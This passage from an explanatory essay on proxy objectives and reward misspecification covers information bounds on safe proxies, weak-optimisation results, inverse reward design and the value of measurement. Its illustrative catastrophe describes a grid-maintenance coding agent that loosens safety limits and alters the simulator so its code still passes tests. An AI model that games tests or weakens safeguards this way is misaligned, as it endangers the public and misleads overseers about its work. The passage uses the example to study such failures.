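The bracket reflects the information needed to find a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If any given outcome is attainable in one environment in a thousand, her proxy has to contain something like a contingency plan with a thousand safe outcomes. With τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits, so the total depends almost entirely on p:

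| Highest average attainability p | Bits needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |

Each comparison a person makes between two outputs provides at most one bit of information, so a million comparisons would not be enough for the third row. But a language model's training text also contains information about what people want, which counts towards the total.

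Their example of a catastrophe is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer could rule out this trick after seeing it, but the theorem is about how many tricks she would have to rule out in advance.

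Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is too demanding to meet in practice, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the plan might need millions or billions of them. I find this step weak because the theorem counts the bits needed to reach *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description.

Independence between outcomes is also a very strong assumption. Under it, an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical blackout. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members have equal rewards, and the same formula then holds with p as the attainability of a group. They suggest that p would stay tiny, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. A broad group such as "the lights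 stay on and nobody is hurt" may be attainable in nearly every environment, and then the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem therefore shows that a safe objective could require an enormous amount of information, but it doesn't establish whether real ones do.

### Limiting the agent's capability

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls *Goldilocks' Law*. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the agent maximises

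λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL,

where KL is its divergence from a default that picks at random among the best policies available to someone with no information. A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. The sets of policies and outcomes are now finite. Suppose there is some chance that these default policies differ in true value. Then for any information budget, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the default.

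The proof uses a proxy made of a little true reward and a lot of independent noise. At λ = 0 the agent follows the default. As λ starts to increase, expected true value rises at a rate proportional to how much the default policies differ in true value. Weakly optimising a poor proxy can therefore increase true value.

The proof covers one convenient proxy, and the gain may be very small. It doesn't show which λ a designer should use with the proxy she has. Nor does it show that weak optimisation is always safe, since if raising the proxy lowers true utility, optimising it does harm from the start.

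### Treating the proxy as evidence

The optimiser could treat the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted, including what she might have left out, instead of taking it literally. Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues published a method for this in 2017, called *inverse reward design*. It assumes that the designer chose a proxy that would produce good behaviour in the settings she had in mind, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards would explain her choice.

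Suppose a designer rewards a delivery robot for the parcels it delivers and doesn't mention lawns. The robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance that lawns matter to her. If she developed the proxy on a paved site, she would have left lawns out whether or not they mattered, so the robot's estimate stays at 50%. But suppose she developed it on a site with lawns, where she would have left them out one time in ten if they mattered and nine times in ten if they didn't. Then the omission lowers the estimate to 10%.

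Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut across a lawn. The faster delivery adds 1 unit of utility, but crossing the lawn subtracts 3 if lawns matter. If the proxy omits lawns for reasons unrelated to whether they matter, the shortcut loses 0.5 units on average, and the robot keeps off the grass. It takes the shortcut, for an average gain of 0.7, when the omission is good evidence that lawns don't matter.

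This is the averaged proxy again, with the probabilities taken from the designer's behaviour. It has the same weakness, in that lawns have to be among the things the robot considers. The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how carefully designers write proxies.

The robot in the first case could also ask whether lawns matter. If it learned the answer for certain, it would take the shortcut half the time and gain 0.5 units on average, which is the most that asking could be worth. Marklund and colleagues recommend this kind of continual learning. The designer comments on what she sees the agent do, and the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of and infers from the environment what she wants. Their theorem about bits does not cover agents that keep learning about the objective, and they leave open when such learning would prevent a catastrophe.

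### Paying to measure

Asking a question is a way of measuring that takes few resources, and a designer can also use methods that take more. By Neth's rule, these methods are worth using as long as the resources they take are worth less than the shortfall, which is 2.40 for the schools.

The rule compares measurement only with maximising the proxy, but a ministry can also do neither. The school at (3, 3) has a true utility of 6 without intervention, and the best achievable is 6.64, so measurement is worth at most 0.64 there. In general, when maximising the proxy does harm, measurement is worth at most the shortfall minus that harm.

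We can express the same limits in teaching time. Suppose inspections use up part of the 20 units and the school splits the rest perfectly. The school does worse than one that teaches only the test if inspections take more than 11.3 units, and worse than the school at (3, 3) with no targets if they take more than 4.

A designer doesn't have to measure everything. The table shows the gain from adding attributes to the ranking system's proxy one at a time, for both squared and doubling costs.

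| Attributes in the proxy | True utility, squared costs and floors at 0 | True utility, doubling costs and floors at −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue and quality | 14.1 | −8.0 |
| Revenue, quality and diversity | 17.3 | 6.2 |
| All four | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With squared costs, adding diversity to the proxy is worth 3.2 units. Because the system started at 16, that gain is enough to turn a harmful proxy into a helpful one. With doubling costs and low floors, adding diversity is worth 14.2 units.

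Measuring an attribute some of the time can be enough. Suppose the ministry inspects a random 5% of schools, counts w there at twenty times its normal weight, and ignores it everywhere else. A school's expected score is then m + w, the same as if the ministry had inspected every school, so a head teacher who maximises his expected score has no reason to neglect w. This works only if schools can't predict the inspections or temporarily improve w for them. It also makes each head teacher's score depend more on chance, a risk people dislike and want compensation for.

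Before paying for any of this, the ministry has to estimate the gain, which depends heavily on how far an unmeasured attribute could fall, as the last table shows. If nobody has ever measured the attribute, a small trial inspection may be the cheapest way to estimate that.
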